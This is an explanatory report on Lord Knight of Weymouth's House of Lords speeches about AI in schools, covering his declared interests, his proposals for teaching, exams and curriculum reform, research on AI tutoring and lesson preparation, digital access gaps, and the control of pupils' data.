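# Lord Knight of Weymouth on generative AI in schools: his House of Lords interventions since 2023

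## Who is Lord Knight, and when has he spoken about AI in schools?

Jim Knight, Lord Knight of Weymouth, is a former schools minister and a Labour member of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. Since 2023 he has spoken there several times about AI in schools, covering what it could do for teachers, how it might change exams, which pupils could lose out and who should control their data. He chairs a trust that runs state schools and a company that sells AI software for use in them. His two fullest speeches on the subject were on 23 November 2023 and 18 December 2024, and he spoke again on 5 June 2026 in a wider debate on AI and society.

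### Career

Knight was MP for South Dorset from 2001 to 2010. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* lists him as schools minister from 5 May 2006 to 9 June 2009. He was then a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions for the last eleven months of that Labour government. After losing his seat, he entered the Lords on 23 June 2010, according to his TheyWorkForYou profile, *Lord Knight of Weymouth*.

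Knight told the Lords in 2023 that as schools minister he had signed off the "harnessing technology" grants, which paid for many classroom whiteboards. He later joined the executive team of Tes Global, an education business, where he managed a library of teacher-made lesson materials with more than a million downloads a day. Both accounts come from his speeches on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes Hansard, the official report of what members say in Parliament.

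Lord Knight has chaired E-ACT, a multi-academy trust, since 2021. Such trusts are charities that run state schools outside local council control, with money from the Department for Education (DfE), the ministry responsible for schools in England. E-ACT had 38 schools by 2026, according to the biography of him that FED, an education group, published for its summit (FED, 2026). He also chairs the Council of British International Schools and STEM Learning, which trains science and maths teachers.

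UK Parliament's *Lord Knight of Weymouth* lists him as a member of the Communications and Digital Committee from 31 January 2024. This cross-party group of peers examines the media and technology industries. From January to November 2023, he sat on a temporary committee on education for 11 to 16-year-olds.

Knight stood in on Labour's front bench for a data bill in December 2023, when the party was in opposition. Since Labour entered government in July 2024, he has been a backbencher, free to press ministers of his own party. He does not always vote with them. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Knight of Weymouth Alert Sample* (2025) lists him among 18 Labour peers who voted the opposite way from 114 others on the Data (Use and Access) Bill on 19 May 2025.

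### The interests he has declared

Most members of the Lords draw no salary, and many work elsewhere. The House's code of conduct therefore requires them to enter relevant outside interests in the House of Lords' public *Register of Lords' Interests* (2023) and to declare them again when they speak on a related subject. An interest is relevant if a reasonable member of the public might think it could influence what the member does in Parliament. A declaration does not stop a member from speaking or voting, but it lets listeners take the interest into account.

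Knight declared his interests at the start of each of his three main speeches on AI. The 2023 list is in Parallel Parliament's *Educational Technology Debate* (2023). The 2024 list is in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), which also includes his speeches on data law. The 2026 list is in the recent speeches on TheyWorkForYou. The descriptions below draw on his own words and on Consolidate's *Lord Knight of Weymouth*, a copy of his register entries.

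| Interest | What it does | 23 Nov 2023 | 18 Dec 2024 | 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century-Tech | Sells AI software that tailors work to each pupil | Chair | Chair | Named |
| Educate Ventures Research | Advises educators and schools on AI | Chair | Board member | – |
| Goodnotes | Makes a note-taking app with AI features | Client of Suklaa | – | Named |
| Good Future Foundation | Charity that helps teachers understand AI | – | Trustee | Named |
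| E-ACT | Runs state schools | Chair | – | – |
| Suklaa | Education consultancy | Director | – | – |
| Iris Software | Software supplier | Client of Suklaa | – | – |
| Macat | Teaches and tests critical thinking | Director | – | – |
| AI in Education | Advises schools on AI | Political adviser | – | – |

Timing explains some of the gaps. Knight registered his trusteeship of the Good Future Foundation only in April 2024, and his interests in Macat and Iris ended in December 2023 and April 2024. Timing does not explain why he left E-ACT out of the later two declarations, since he still chaired it in 2026. His tie to Goodnotes is also unclear. The register lists it as a client of Suklaa, but in November 2024 he told the House he was a director of it.

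That same month, in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), he said that none of his interests involved building large language models, though Century-Tech and Goodnotes used them to improve their products. Four weeks later he admitted that he had hesitated over whether to speak on pupils' data at all, because of the companies he was involved with.

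### What he means by AI

Generative AI is software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or other content in response to a request. The systems that produce text use large language models, which developers train on huge quantities of writing to predict how a passage is likely to continue. By 2026 more than half of people aged 16 and over used generative AI, according to the House of Lords Library (2026). A teacher might ask for a lesson plan or quiz questions, and a pupil might ask for an essay. Education Hub's *AI in schools and colleges* (2025), a guide on the DfE's blog, says teachers may use AI for planning, making resources, marking and feedback.

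Knight mostly uses the broader terms "AI" and "technology", and he includes adaptive learning software, which chooses a pupil's next task from earlier answers and was in schools well before ChatGPT. Much of what he says applies to edtech in general, meaning any technology for teaching, learning or running schools. He sometimes refers specifically to generative AI. For example, he predicted that generative AI and robotics would soon combine when he opened a debate on lifelong learning, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *School Accountability and Intervention* (2025).

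### What a peer can get from a minister

An oral question goes on the order paper in advance, so the minister arrives with a prepared reply. The peer who asked it may put one follow-up, other members join in, and the exchange lasts about ten minutes. It gives the public a short statement of the government's position, though a minister who would rather not answer can usually avoid doing so with a sentence or two.

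Knight spoke in November 2023 in a Question for Short Debate, where one peer asks a question and others speak to it. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a peer with no party) who chairs the children's digital rights charity 5Rights Foundation, had asked how the government assessed edtech's effects on pupils' results, social development and privacy (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Peers held the debate in Grand Committee, which sits outside the main chamber and takes no votes. Speakers in a debate have room to make an argument, but the minister replies once, at the end, to all of them together, and can leave any single point unanswered.

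An amendment to a bill proposes exact wording, which gives the minister less room to be vague. The minister has to accept it, offer an alternative or explain the refusal. If the minister refuses an amendment in Grand Committee, the peer who proposed it normally withdraws it, then decides whether to bring it back at a later stage and force a vote. Peers can also add their names to a colleague's amendment. Knight did this in 2024 for Kidron's Amendment 141, on a code for pupils' data, and in January 2026 for Amendment 91, which UK Parliament lists as a proposal for guidance on screen use.

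Written questions are useful for getting facts and figures, and departments normally reply within ten working days. Parallel Parliament's *Education* (2025) lists one peer's question on generative AI in schools, which was submitted on 12 June 2025 and answered on 26 June. Replies can contain little detail. For example, Knight asked the DfE whether it had assessed how Oak National Academy, which provides free lesson materials to teachers in England, would affect publishers before turning it into a public body. He also asked whether the department had sought evidence from publishers once Oak's full scope and budget were known. Parallel Parliament shows identical answers to both questions, referring him to a business case that the DfE published in November 2022.

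### Two exchanges at question time

The Lords discussed pupils' use of AI on 19 January 2023, seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Lord Hampton, a crossbencher who teaches at a state secondary school in north London, asked what the government was doing about it, particularly in creative subjects. Baroness Barran, then the Conservative education minister in the Lords, replied that AI could reduce workload and improve accessibility. She added that pupils now sat most GCSE and A-level assessments under exam conditions without internet access.

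Hampton described an A-level product design student who had photographed a cardboard model, fed the picture into free software with three parameters and received 20 original designs within minutes. He judged the designs to be degree standard and asked when ministers would meet teachers and exam boards to design a curriculum that embraced such tools. Barran said she was meeting the head of Ofqual, the exams regulator, the following week. Baroness Chapman of Darlington, a Labour peer, raised pupils' unequal access to the technology, and Barran pointed to work on school wi-fi. Knight does not appear in the full transcript of the exchange (Parallel Parliament, 2023), but he raised exams, the curriculum and unequal access in his own speech ten months later.

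His oral question of 30 July 2024 was about AI regulation in general. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, promised a public consultation, followed by legislation aimed at "a handful of companies" building the most powerful systems. The law would also put the AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, on a statutory footing.

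In his follow-up question, Knight raised the harm that deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI, could do to elections. He asked whether the government would regulate political advertising, as a Lords committee he had served on recommended in 2020. Jones cited the government's election security teams and the Online Safety Act's new duties on social media platforms, and said ministers were still assessing whether they needed further legislation. Other peers asked about facial recognition, copyright, standards in public life, the EU's AI law and jobs, but nobody in the transcript from Parallel Parliament (2024) mentioned schools.

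### His interventions, 2023 to 2026

Westminster Brief's online archive, *Lord Knight of Weymouth*, prints other peers' words under Knight's name on at least four dates (1 May and 4 June 2025, and 26 February and 16 March 2026), so anyone tracing his speeches needs to check who is speaking. One of these speakers declares an interest as director of the Free Speech Union, and another is a former ITV and BBC journalist. The speech archived for 1 May 2025 is by a member of the Knowledge Schools Trust. Knight's own speech that day, in Parallel Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2025), opens by mentioning his chairmanship of E-ACT.

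The table leaves out those four entries. It includes some speeches in which schools or AI came up only in passing, and gives approximate dates where the exact day is uncertain.

| Date | Proceeding | What he raised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Grand Committee debate on Oak | Argued that a state-funded publisher would harm British education companies | Parallel Parliament |
| Autumn 2023 | Debate on music education | Warned that the curriculum prepares children to lose out to technology | Parallel Parliament |
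| 14 Nov 2023 | Follow-up to another peer's oral question | Asked about regulating the ownership of data across sectors, citing Elon Musk | Parallel Parliament |
| 14 Nov 2023 | King's Speech debate | Linked creative and design subjects to work alongside AI | Parallel Parliament |
| 23 Nov 2023 | Question for Short Debate on edtech | First full speech on AI in schools | Parallel Parliament |
| Dec 2023 | Second reading, Data Protection and Digital Information Bill | Criticised weaker safeguards against automated decisions | Parallel Parliament |
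| 2023 or early 2024 | Written question to the DfE | Asked how it would develop workforce skills for AI | Parallel Parliament |
| Early 2024 | Committee, Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill | Reported exam markers' complaints about management by algorithm | Parallel Parliament |
| July 2024 | King's Speech debate | Hoped that linked public data would help teachers understand pupils' lives | Parallel Parliament |
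| 30 July 2024 | Oral question | AI regulation, deepfakes and elections | Parallel Parliament |
| 19 Nov 2024 | Second reading, Data (Use and Access) Bill | Asked whether data-sharing powers could support digital records of learning | Parallel Parliament |
| 21 Nov 2024 | Debate on large language models | Suggested British models for public services, education included | Parallel Parliament |
| 13 Dec 2024 | Debate on a bill about public bodies' algorithms | Recalled the A-level grading scandal of 2020 | Parallel Parliament |
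| 18 Dec 2024 | Grand Committee, Data (Use and Access) Bill | Second full speech, in support of Amendment 141 | Parallel Parliament |
| 6 Feb 2025 | Debate on lifelong learning, which he opened | Said AI is good at what schools assess and poor at basic human abilities | Parallel Parliament |
| 1 May 2025 | Second reading, Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill | Proposed technology that blocks phones inside school grounds; did not mention AI | Parallel Parliament |
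| 10 June 2025 | Communications and Digital Committee hearing | Questioned ministers on media literacy | Parallel Parliament |
| 23 June 2025 | Committee, Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill | Spoke five times, including on his own Amendment 458A and on media literacy | Westminster Brief |
| 2025 or 2026 | Written question | Asked whether ministers would publish Oak's market impact assessment in full | TheyWorkForYou |
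| 21 Jan 2026 | Further debate on the same schools bill | Supported Amendment 91 on screen use | Westminster Brief |
| 5 June 2026 | Archbishop of Canterbury's debate on AI and society | Called moral leadership on AI vital | TheyWorkForYou |

None of the oral questions here concerns AI in schools. His exchanges with ministers on that subject came mostly through debates and bills, where the minister replies to all the speakers at the end.

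Knight seems not to have spoken in two debates where one would expect him to. On 18 September 2025 Lord Holmes, in *Amendment 493*, opened a discussion of edtech in the schools bill. Parallel Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2025) records Kidron asking the minister, Baroness Smith of Malvern, why it took decades to put rules in place. Parallel Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) records Lord Tarassenko's proposal, on 3 February 2026, for an official register of software that pupils may use in school. Westminster Brief has no entry for Knight on either day. TheyWorkForYou gives some confirmation for February, since its list of his speeches goes straight from the schools bill in January to a statement on the schools white paper on 24 February. The only evidence for September is Westminster Brief, which is a faulty archive, so he probably did not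 speak that day, but this is not certain.

By July 2026, TheyWorkForYou had added one speech Knight gave after the Archbishop's debate. It was about young people not in education, employment or training. No later intervention by him on AI in schools has been found.

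## How does he think AI should change teaching, learning and exams?

Knight argues that schools will gain little from AI if they add it to lessons and exams that otherwise stay the same. He wants software to take over administration and some instruction, so that teachers can spend more time with pupils in person. The curriculum and exams would have to change too, because he thinks they reward the kind of recall that machines do best. His speeches of November 2023 and December 2024 cover teaching, and one from July 2024 has most of the detail on exams.

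### New technology in an unchanged school

His main evidence is his own mistake in funding whiteboards. In the November 2023 debate, he said he was not sure they made "a massive difference", because the government had not trained teachers to change their methods to suit them (House of Lords, 2023). He gave no figures, so this is a former minister's impression.

He also conceded to sceptics that if the country wants to keep handwritten exams in sports halls for ever, "perhaps we do not need technology". Schools have prepared pupils for these exams for 50 to 70 years and know how to do it.

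Knight said he was guided by SAMR, a model devised by the American education specialist Ruben Puentedura. It sorts uses of classroom technology into four levels by how much they change the task. The table applies it to a Year 8 history essay on why a town grew in the nineteenth century.

| Level | What the technology does | The essay |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replaces an older tool and does the same job | Pupils type the essay instead of writing it by hand |
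| Augmentation | Replaces an older tool and does the job better | Software points out spelling mistakes and unsupported claims before pupils hand the essay in |
| Modification | Lets the teacher redesign much of the task | Pupils draft in a shared document, where classmates and a chatbot challenge their argument and they must reply |
| Redefinition | Allows a task that was not possible before | Pupils build an online map of the town's growth from census records, and a class in another town questions them about it by video |

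Knight thinks schools make "proper gains" only at the last two levels. A teacher who uses an electronic whiteboard as a brighter blackboard is still at the first level.

Erica Hamilton, Joshua Rosenberg and Mete Akcaoglu made three main criticisms of the SAMR model in a 2016 review in the journal *TechTrends*. The model leaves out context, such as a school's equipment and its pupils' needs. Its ranking implies that a higher level is always better, when a simple substitution may suit a particular lesson. It also focuses on what pupils produce with the technology, at the expense of how they learn. SAMR classifies lessons, and placing a lesson at the top level does not show that pupils learned more from it.

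### What he would hand over to AI

Knight prefers to describe AI as a "co-pilot" that assists the teacher but leaves the teacher in charge. The software would track what each pupil can do and report the gaps. For example, a science teacher might learn before a lesson that nine pupils confuse mass with weight, and take them aside. Knight also wants "formative assessment on the fly", meaning checks on pupils' understanding during a lesson, while the teacher still has time to explain something again.

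In flipped learning, pupils study new material at home, often on a screen, and use lesson time to discuss and apply it. Knight, in *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*, said in December 2024 that school then becomes "a much more profoundly human endeavour". He acknowledged that this works only where pupils have good access to technology at home. They also have to do the work before the lesson.

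He said he had "some issues with AI in the world of tutoring" in "certain circumstances", though he thought some of it could help with flipped learning. He did not say which circumstances, but later in the speech he worried that poorer children might be taught only by machines, which may be one of them.

Knight also thinks AI would make project work easier to run. Thirty pupils following their own interests will cover different parts of a subject, but the teacher still has to get through the curriculum. Knight suggested AI tools could link what pupils learn in a project back to the curriculum. Software could also take over many administrative tasks, which he expected to help schools keep teachers.

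Baroness Barran, replying for the government in November 2023, "absolutely" agreed with him about the co-pilot. She said there had perhaps been too much focus on using technology to substitute for things teachers already did and too little on enhancing what they could do, which is close to Knight's own point about SAMR. But she said the government would actively encourage a technology in classrooms only where there was robust evidence of its impact.

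### Does AI save teachers time?

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in schools, tested part of the workload claim in 2024. It paid for the trial with the Hg Foundation, and the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran it. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) describes the ten-week randomised trial, which involved 259 science teachers of Year 7 or Year 8 in 68 schools.

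The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT alongside a guide to support them to use it* describes a trial in which schools were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT or not. The ChatGPT group had 129 teachers in 34 schools, who also received a guide to using it well. The other teachers prepared lessons without generative AI.

Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, compared with 81.5 minutes for teachers without it, according to NFER's *ChatGPT for lesson planning and preparation*, a poster for schools. That is 25.3 minutes (31%) less. The researchers found no evidence of a difference in the quality of the lesson materials.

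The trial supports Knight on workload, but the 25 minutes saved is only about 1% of a 40-hour week. However, the trial covered just one subject in two year groups, and today's models are much more capable than the ChatGPT of summer 2024. The same teachers got both ChatGPT and the guide, so the saving can't be credited to ChatGPT alone. Less preparation time also doesn't necessarily mean more attention for pupils. Some teachers may finish work earlier instead, which could still help schools retain them.

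Teachers' own estimates are much higher. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, US public school teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week. The survey covered more kinds of work than the English trial. It also had no comparison group, and these teachers had chosen to use AI.

### Do pupils learn more with it?

The evidence suggests that AI's effect on learning depends heavily on how the software behaves. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a trial in the journal *PNAS* involving nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. One group practised maths with a standard chatbot built on GPT-4, another used a tutoring version that followed teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI.

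During practice, pupils with the standard chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. The pupils then sat an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had never had AI, those who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% lower and those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same. The chatbot had helped pupils get through the exercises without learning the maths.

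A smaller British trial had a better result. Google and Eedi, a maths teaching company, tested a tutoring model with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools in 2025. Human tutors checked each AI message before the pupil saw it, and approved about three-quarters with little or no editing. Pupils who had this help solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The trial was exploratory, and the companies were testing their own technology.

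Knight's caution about tutoring fits these results. Neither trial tested flipped learning, but a pupil who learns new material at home from a general chatbot is more like the Turkish pupils who did worse than the British pupils, whose tutors were watching.

### "Outcompeted by machines"

Knight has argued repeatedly since autumn 2023 that schools should change what they teach because the curriculum prepares children badly for competition with machines. On 18 October that year Knight (2023), in *Access to Musical Education in School Debate*, said it was "equipping our children to be outcompeted by technology". He said people's advantage over machines was "to be better humans", and he thought music would help children do that. Five weeks later he described a future in which pupils sit alone at screens cramming for tests, then leave school unable to compete with machines that reproduce knowledge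 more accurately.

He repeated the claim in July 2024, when he said that AI would always beat people who could only repeat facts. In December 2024 he blamed a "slightly Victorian" school system. On 5 June 2026, in the Archbishop of Canterbury's debate on AI and society, he said that testing trains pupils "to absorb content and produce predicted answers, much as we train AI models" (House of Lords, 2026). He said AI was better at this, and that young people knew it and were losing hope.

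Knight wanted schools to develop empathy, judgment and care for others instead. He suspected that future jobs would lie in a "relational economy", where customers pay for human contact, live performance and things made specially for them. But he admitted that nobody yet knew how AI would affect work. He also told peers that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped him summarise the philosophy behind the speech.

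He also worried about relationships outside school. He cited a survey of 1,000 boys aged 12 to 16 by the campaign group Male Allies UK, in which 26% preferred the attention of an AI companion to real human connection. He feared that a generation would retreat to their bedrooms and that their mental health would suffer. According to the House of Lords Library briefing for the debate, there was limited evidence of how AI affects relationships, and companionship was the least common use of AI in the UK in 2025. The survey result is compatible with that ranking because the 26% figure measures preference, not use.

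On 16 July 2026 he returned to jobs, in a speech that TheyWorkForYou lists under his name. He said AI was removing "the very junior roles that are a way in", according to the House of Lords' *Government Record on Education, Employment and Welfare* (2026). Nine days earlier, MPs had heard that AI affects entry-level jobs first, but also that 95% of firms using it reported no change in staff numbers, according to the House of Commons Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026).

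Even if Knight is right about jobs, it is not obvious what schools should do. Baroness Evans of Bowes Park, the Conservative who opened the July debate, also said that entry-level jobs were disappearing, but she concluded that young people would need "higher levels of knowledge" and worried that curriculum reform would make schooling less rigorous. A good argument for her view is that a pupil who knows little about a subject cannot easily tell when an AI's answer is wrong. Knight still wants schools to teach knowledge, but he objects to an education that goes no further than repeating it.

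### The exams he wants

The committee on 11 to 16 education that Knight sat on in 2023 found the system too focused on academic learning and written exams, according to ASE's *Launch of Lords report on 11 to 16 education*. When peers debated its report on 26 July 2024, Knight (2024), in *Education for 11 to 16 Year-olds (Committee Report) Debate*, made his own proposals:

- Pupils would take graded tests in literacy and numeracy when they were ready, as they do in music. He suggested a similar approach for digital skills and speaking.
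- Extended projects would assess much of pupils' teamwork, problem-solving and creativity.
- Conventional exams would continue for technical skills and knowledge, but pupils would take fewer assessments at 16.
- Pupils would leave with a portfolio of results that universities and employers could use.

To make room, he would cut detail from the curriculum and let teachers choose more of the content. He thought pupils did too much calculation by hand in maths, when machines now calculate better, and wanted them to work with data in science and the humanities as well.

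Pupils can get AI to do their projects and portfolios for them. In December 2024 Knight suggested using vivas, exams in which pupils answer questions aloud. He said AI could make vivas "much more affordable and reliable", and that it was hard to use AI to cheat in one. Time is a real obstacle, since a teacher who gives each of 30 pupils 15 minutes needs seven and a half hours, and he did not explain how AI would reduce this. If AI asked the questions or marked the answers, exam boards would need to show that it treated nervous pupils and different accents fairly. His point about cheating is strongest when the pupil is in a room with an examiner, because a pupil at home could read answers from a second screen.

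### How governments have responded

Barran did not accept his criticism of the curriculum in November 2023. She defended a "knowledge-rich" approach, which sets out in detail the facts and ideas that pupils should learn in each subject. She cited PIRLS, an international reading test in which England's nine- and ten-year-olds came fourth of the 43 countries that tested pupils at the same time in 2021. That is a good result, but it is weak evidence about GCSEs, which pupils take at 16. England's score also barely changed, from 559 in 2016 to 558 in 2021.

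Knight (2025), in *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate*, answered a similar defence based on PISA, which tests 15-year-olds. He said England's performance had stagnated in reading and maths and fallen in science, while young people's life satisfaction had "plummeted". A country can rise in the PISA rankings without improving if other countries' scores fall.

Labour's Curriculum and Assessment Review, led by Professor Becky Francis, gave Knight some of what he wanted when it reported on 5 November 2025. The review recommended cutting GCSE exam time by at least 10%, and the government responded by promising to cut it by about two and a half to three hours for the average pupil. Ministers also dropped the EBacc, a measure of how many pupils took a set of academic GCSEs, which Knight had criticised for squeezing out creative subjects. They agreed to replace the computer science GCSE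 with a broader one in computing.

In the House of Lords debate *Curriculum and Assessment Review* on 26 March 2026, a Conservative peer welcomed the retention of the knowledge-rich curriculum and formal exams. The Liberal Democrat Clement-Jones (2026), in *Curriculum and Assessment Review Debate*, complained that the government's response fell short on AI literacy.

Ten days earlier, Knight (2026), in *Media Literacy (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate*, had welcomed the plan to strengthen media literacy in English, citizenship and personal education. Media literacy covers how to judge and create media content. But he dreaded lessons that taught pupils how the media works without letting them make any media themselves. He proposed that pupils produce journalism for existing project qualifications, and declared his work with Pearson, which owns an exam board. He also objected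 to waiting until 2028 for the new curriculum.

By July 2026 he wanted to go much further than the review. He called for the national curriculum to end at 14 and for a single phase to follow until 19, with academic, technical and applied routes. Employers would help design some of the content locally. The government would judge schools partly on whether they reduced pupils' risk of ending up without work, education or training.

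## Which pupils does he fear will lose out, and who should control their data?

Knight fears that pupils without good internet access at home will fall behind, and that the poorest may end up with software instead of teachers. He also wants the public to have more control over the data that schools and their suppliers collect. In 2023 he suggested a trust to manage this data, and in 2024 he backed Baroness Kidron's proposal for a code of practice. Ministers first said it was too early to legislate, then promised a code in January 2025, and were still working on one in November 2026.

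### Access at home

In December 2024 Knight told peers that 7.5 million families were "not connected to and confident to use the internet". He named no source, and the number looks too high. The UK has only about 8 million families with dependent children, so if he meant those, the figure would cover nearly all of them. If he meant all families, with or without children, it would still be roughly two in five. The figure may be for people rather than families. It also combines those who have no connection with those who have one but lack confidence, and these groups need different help.

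In the November 2023 debate, Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, cited more precise figures from a 2023 survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Among people aged 16 to 24, 19% went online only with a smartphone. By another measure, 28% of that age group were "narrow" users, who did no more than four of 13 listed online activities. Although the survey leaves out most school pupils, it suggests that many young people have an internet connection but lack a suitable device for homework.

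Flipped learning depends on home access, as Knight acknowledged, so it could make this gap more serious. In his 2024 speech he put the digital divide "to one side". A year earlier he had said parents also needed the confidence to help with homework on a screen, though he did not want such problems to be "an obstacle to progress".

Giving every pupil a laptop would solve only part of this. In 2023 Kidron told the House of Lords about a UNESCO study of pandemic schooling, in which the children who did better had space, an internet connection, their own device and an engaged adult. She warned against equating pandemic lessons with classroom technology, but flipped learning depends on similar conditions at home. A school could lend out laptops and open a supervised room after lessons, though that would take up some of the staff time flipped learning is supposed to save. Without such help, the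 method favours pupils who already have the most support.

### Who gets a human teacher?

Knight warned briefly that poorer children might end up "taught by machines", with no human teachers. He did not say what would happen to richer children, but Rose Luckin, a professor at the UCL Institute of Education, had drawn this contrast in Tes' *Artificial intelligence ‘risks school apartheid’* (2018). She feared that poor pupils would lose their human teachers while better-off pupils kept a more rounded schooling. In 2023 Knight chaired the board of Educate Ventures Research, which Luckin led.

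The government is now developing AI tutoring with disadvantaged pupils in mind. By late June 2026, ministers had chosen six British companies to help build the tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026). Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reported that tutors feared the tools would lack human oversight and so wanted ministers to consult them first.

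Whether this is what Knight fears depends on what teaching the pupils would otherwise get. Better-off families can pay for human tutors, so a good AI tutor could narrow the gap for a pupil who has no tutor. But if a school used the software to replace a teaching assistant or a small-group lesson, its poorest pupils would get less human teaching. The British trial by Google and Eedi can't settle the question because human tutors supervised the AI.

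On 17 November 2026 the education minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). That is consistent with the tutoring programme only if ministers treat purpose-built tutors differently from general chatbots. Knight's speech in June 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not discuss unequal access or pupils' data.

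### The data trust he suggested in 2023

Schools and their software suppliers can hold records of a child's attendance, test results, discipline and visits to the nurse. Kidron pointed out that learning software can also record whether a child hesitated over a question or misspelled a word. Companies can use this information to improve their products, including AI.

In November 2023 Knight said he was interested in setting up data trusts by law, for education as well as the NHS. A data trust manages data on behalf of other people and has a duty to act in their interests. His version would have three jobs:

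- It would own pupils' data and control how others used it.
- It would decide which companies to work with.
- It would secure a return when companies used the data to train AI and sold the results overseas, and the money would help to fund schools.

For example, a company that wanted 100,000 GCSE scripts to train essay-marking software would apply to the trust instead of approaching hundreds of schools. The trust could remove pupils' names, forbid any use in advertising, and charge a fee or take a share of overseas sales.

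Knight raised the idea in a single sentence and did not say who would run the trust, how it would divide the income or whether parents could refuse. Refusal is the hardest of these, because a trust that raises money from data has a reason to approve more uses than parents would like. In December 2024 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, quoted research on public attitudes that a government unit had carried out with the DfE that year. It found "widespread consensus" that nobody should use pupils' work and data without the explicit agreement of parents, pupils or both. A trust that followed that rule would have less data to offer, and the data might be less representative.

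Baroness Barran, the Conservative minister, took up the financial half of his suggestion. She said the DfE was looking at how to "maximise the value of our educational IP" (intellectual property, such as lesson materials). She did not mention a trust or say who should control pupils' personal data, which is legally separate from who owns a lesson plan or an essay. On privacy, she told Kidron that the DfE was developing a scheme to help schools understand and meet their data protection duties, which left the work with schools.

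### What Amendment 141 would have required

Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. A school is usually the controller and its software supplier the processor. A teacher who has never seen the supplier's systems may therefore have to help judge whether they are lawful.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, already had a Children's code, which sets standards for online services that children are likely to use, but it covers only some edtech. According to the ICO's *The Children’s code and education technologies (edtech)*, a supplier that uses pupils' data beyond the school's instructions becomes a controller, regardless of its label in the contract, and the code then applies. But the school first has to find out what the supplier is doing. Harding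 told the 2023 debate she was shocked that the code did not apply to edtech. Barran replied that the exemptions were for low-risk services that other rules already covered.

Kidron responded with Amendment 141 to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, to which Knight, Harding and the crossbencher Lord Russell of Liverpool added their names. She explained it clause by clause on 18 December 2024 (Hansard, *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 18th Dec 2024*, 2024).

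| Subsection | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | The ICO would have to write a code of practice on children's data in education |
| 2 | The code would cover school management and safeguarding as well as learning, and deal with profiling, security, transparency, parental involvement and evidence that products work |
| 3 | The ICO would have to consider children's rights and ages, support for innovation, and whether the UK benefited from its children's data |
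| 4 | The ICO would have to consult a list of people and organisations |
| 5 | Controllers and processors would have to follow the code in specified circumstances |
| 6 | A certification scheme would let edtech services show that they complied with the code and with data protection law |
| 7 | Suppliers would have to provide evidence that they complied |
| 8 | Definitions |

Subsection 7 would have made the biggest difference to schools. At present, a primary school that wants a reading app has to study the contract, ask where the data goes and decide whether to believe the answer. Under the amendment, the supplier would have had to provide proof, and a certificate could have saved each school from repeating the same checks. Schools would still have had duties, such as deciding which staff could see pupils' records.

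The ICO and the courts must take a statutory code into account when deciding whether an organisation has broken data protection law, although the code does not create a new offence. Kidron complained that whenever she showed ministers a problem, the DfE responded with more guidance for schools and nothing for the companies. Russell said schools were "drowning in guidance".

She also described the misuse of a DfE database of some 28 million students. Between 2018 and 2020 a company with access to it built an age-checking system that it offered to online gambling firms. The case is good evidence of weak control over pupils' data, but weaker evidence for an edtech code in particular, because the access came through a government agency rather than classroom software.

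### Why Knight supported it

Knight's first reason was dependence on a few large companies. He said the government had strongly encouraged schools during Covid to use either Google Classroom or Microsoft 365, which "essentially" cut out British alternatives. The two American companies captured a lot of data, which he said helped them develop further products, though he offered no evidence for this. In 2023, Kidron had cited researchers who traced pupils' data through Google Classroom and ClassDojo, another school app, and reported that it leaked to advertisers and other businesses. She added that the Netherlands had negotiated a contract limiting what data Google's education products could share, so a country can bargain even with a company of that size.

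He also knew of a large international school group, which he did not name and said he did not advise, that had agreed to share all its pupil data with Microsoft for use in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. He was worried because Microsoft had a considerable interest in OpenAI and nobody outside knew exactly where the data was going. A British code might not apply to a group's schools abroad, but the example shows that a single contract can share the data of every pupil in a group.

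His third example was the national pupil database, the DfE's central collection of records on pupils in England. Citing the campaign group Defend Digital Me, he said the government had agreed the database in 2002 on the basis that it would keep the data private and use it only for research. Ten years later it changed the rules. About 2,500 data-sharing arrangements followed, including one to detect universal credit fraud. Knight did not think parents expected their children's school records to be used to check benefit claims.

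Clement-Jones said parents did not know that the DfE held named records, or that it passed data to companies, the Home Office and the police. Lord Lucas, a Conservative who uses the database himself, thought pupils' data could be as valuable as the NHS's if researchers could combine it, and wanted a code partly for that reason. The database's history is also a reason not to rely too heavily on Knight's data trust, since a later government could change a trust's purposes too.

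More generally, Knight feared "privatisation by stealth". If private companies held all the AI, technology and data that schools needed, schools would be beholden to them even while the state still ran the schools.

He was less reliable on consent, saying that children currently exercised their privacy rights through their parents' consent to the use of these platforms. Clement-Jones had just explained that schools often pass data to companies without asking for consent, because the law lets them use the data for a task in the public interest. This makes the case for a code stronger than Knight suggested, because parents cannot withdraw consent they were never asked to give.

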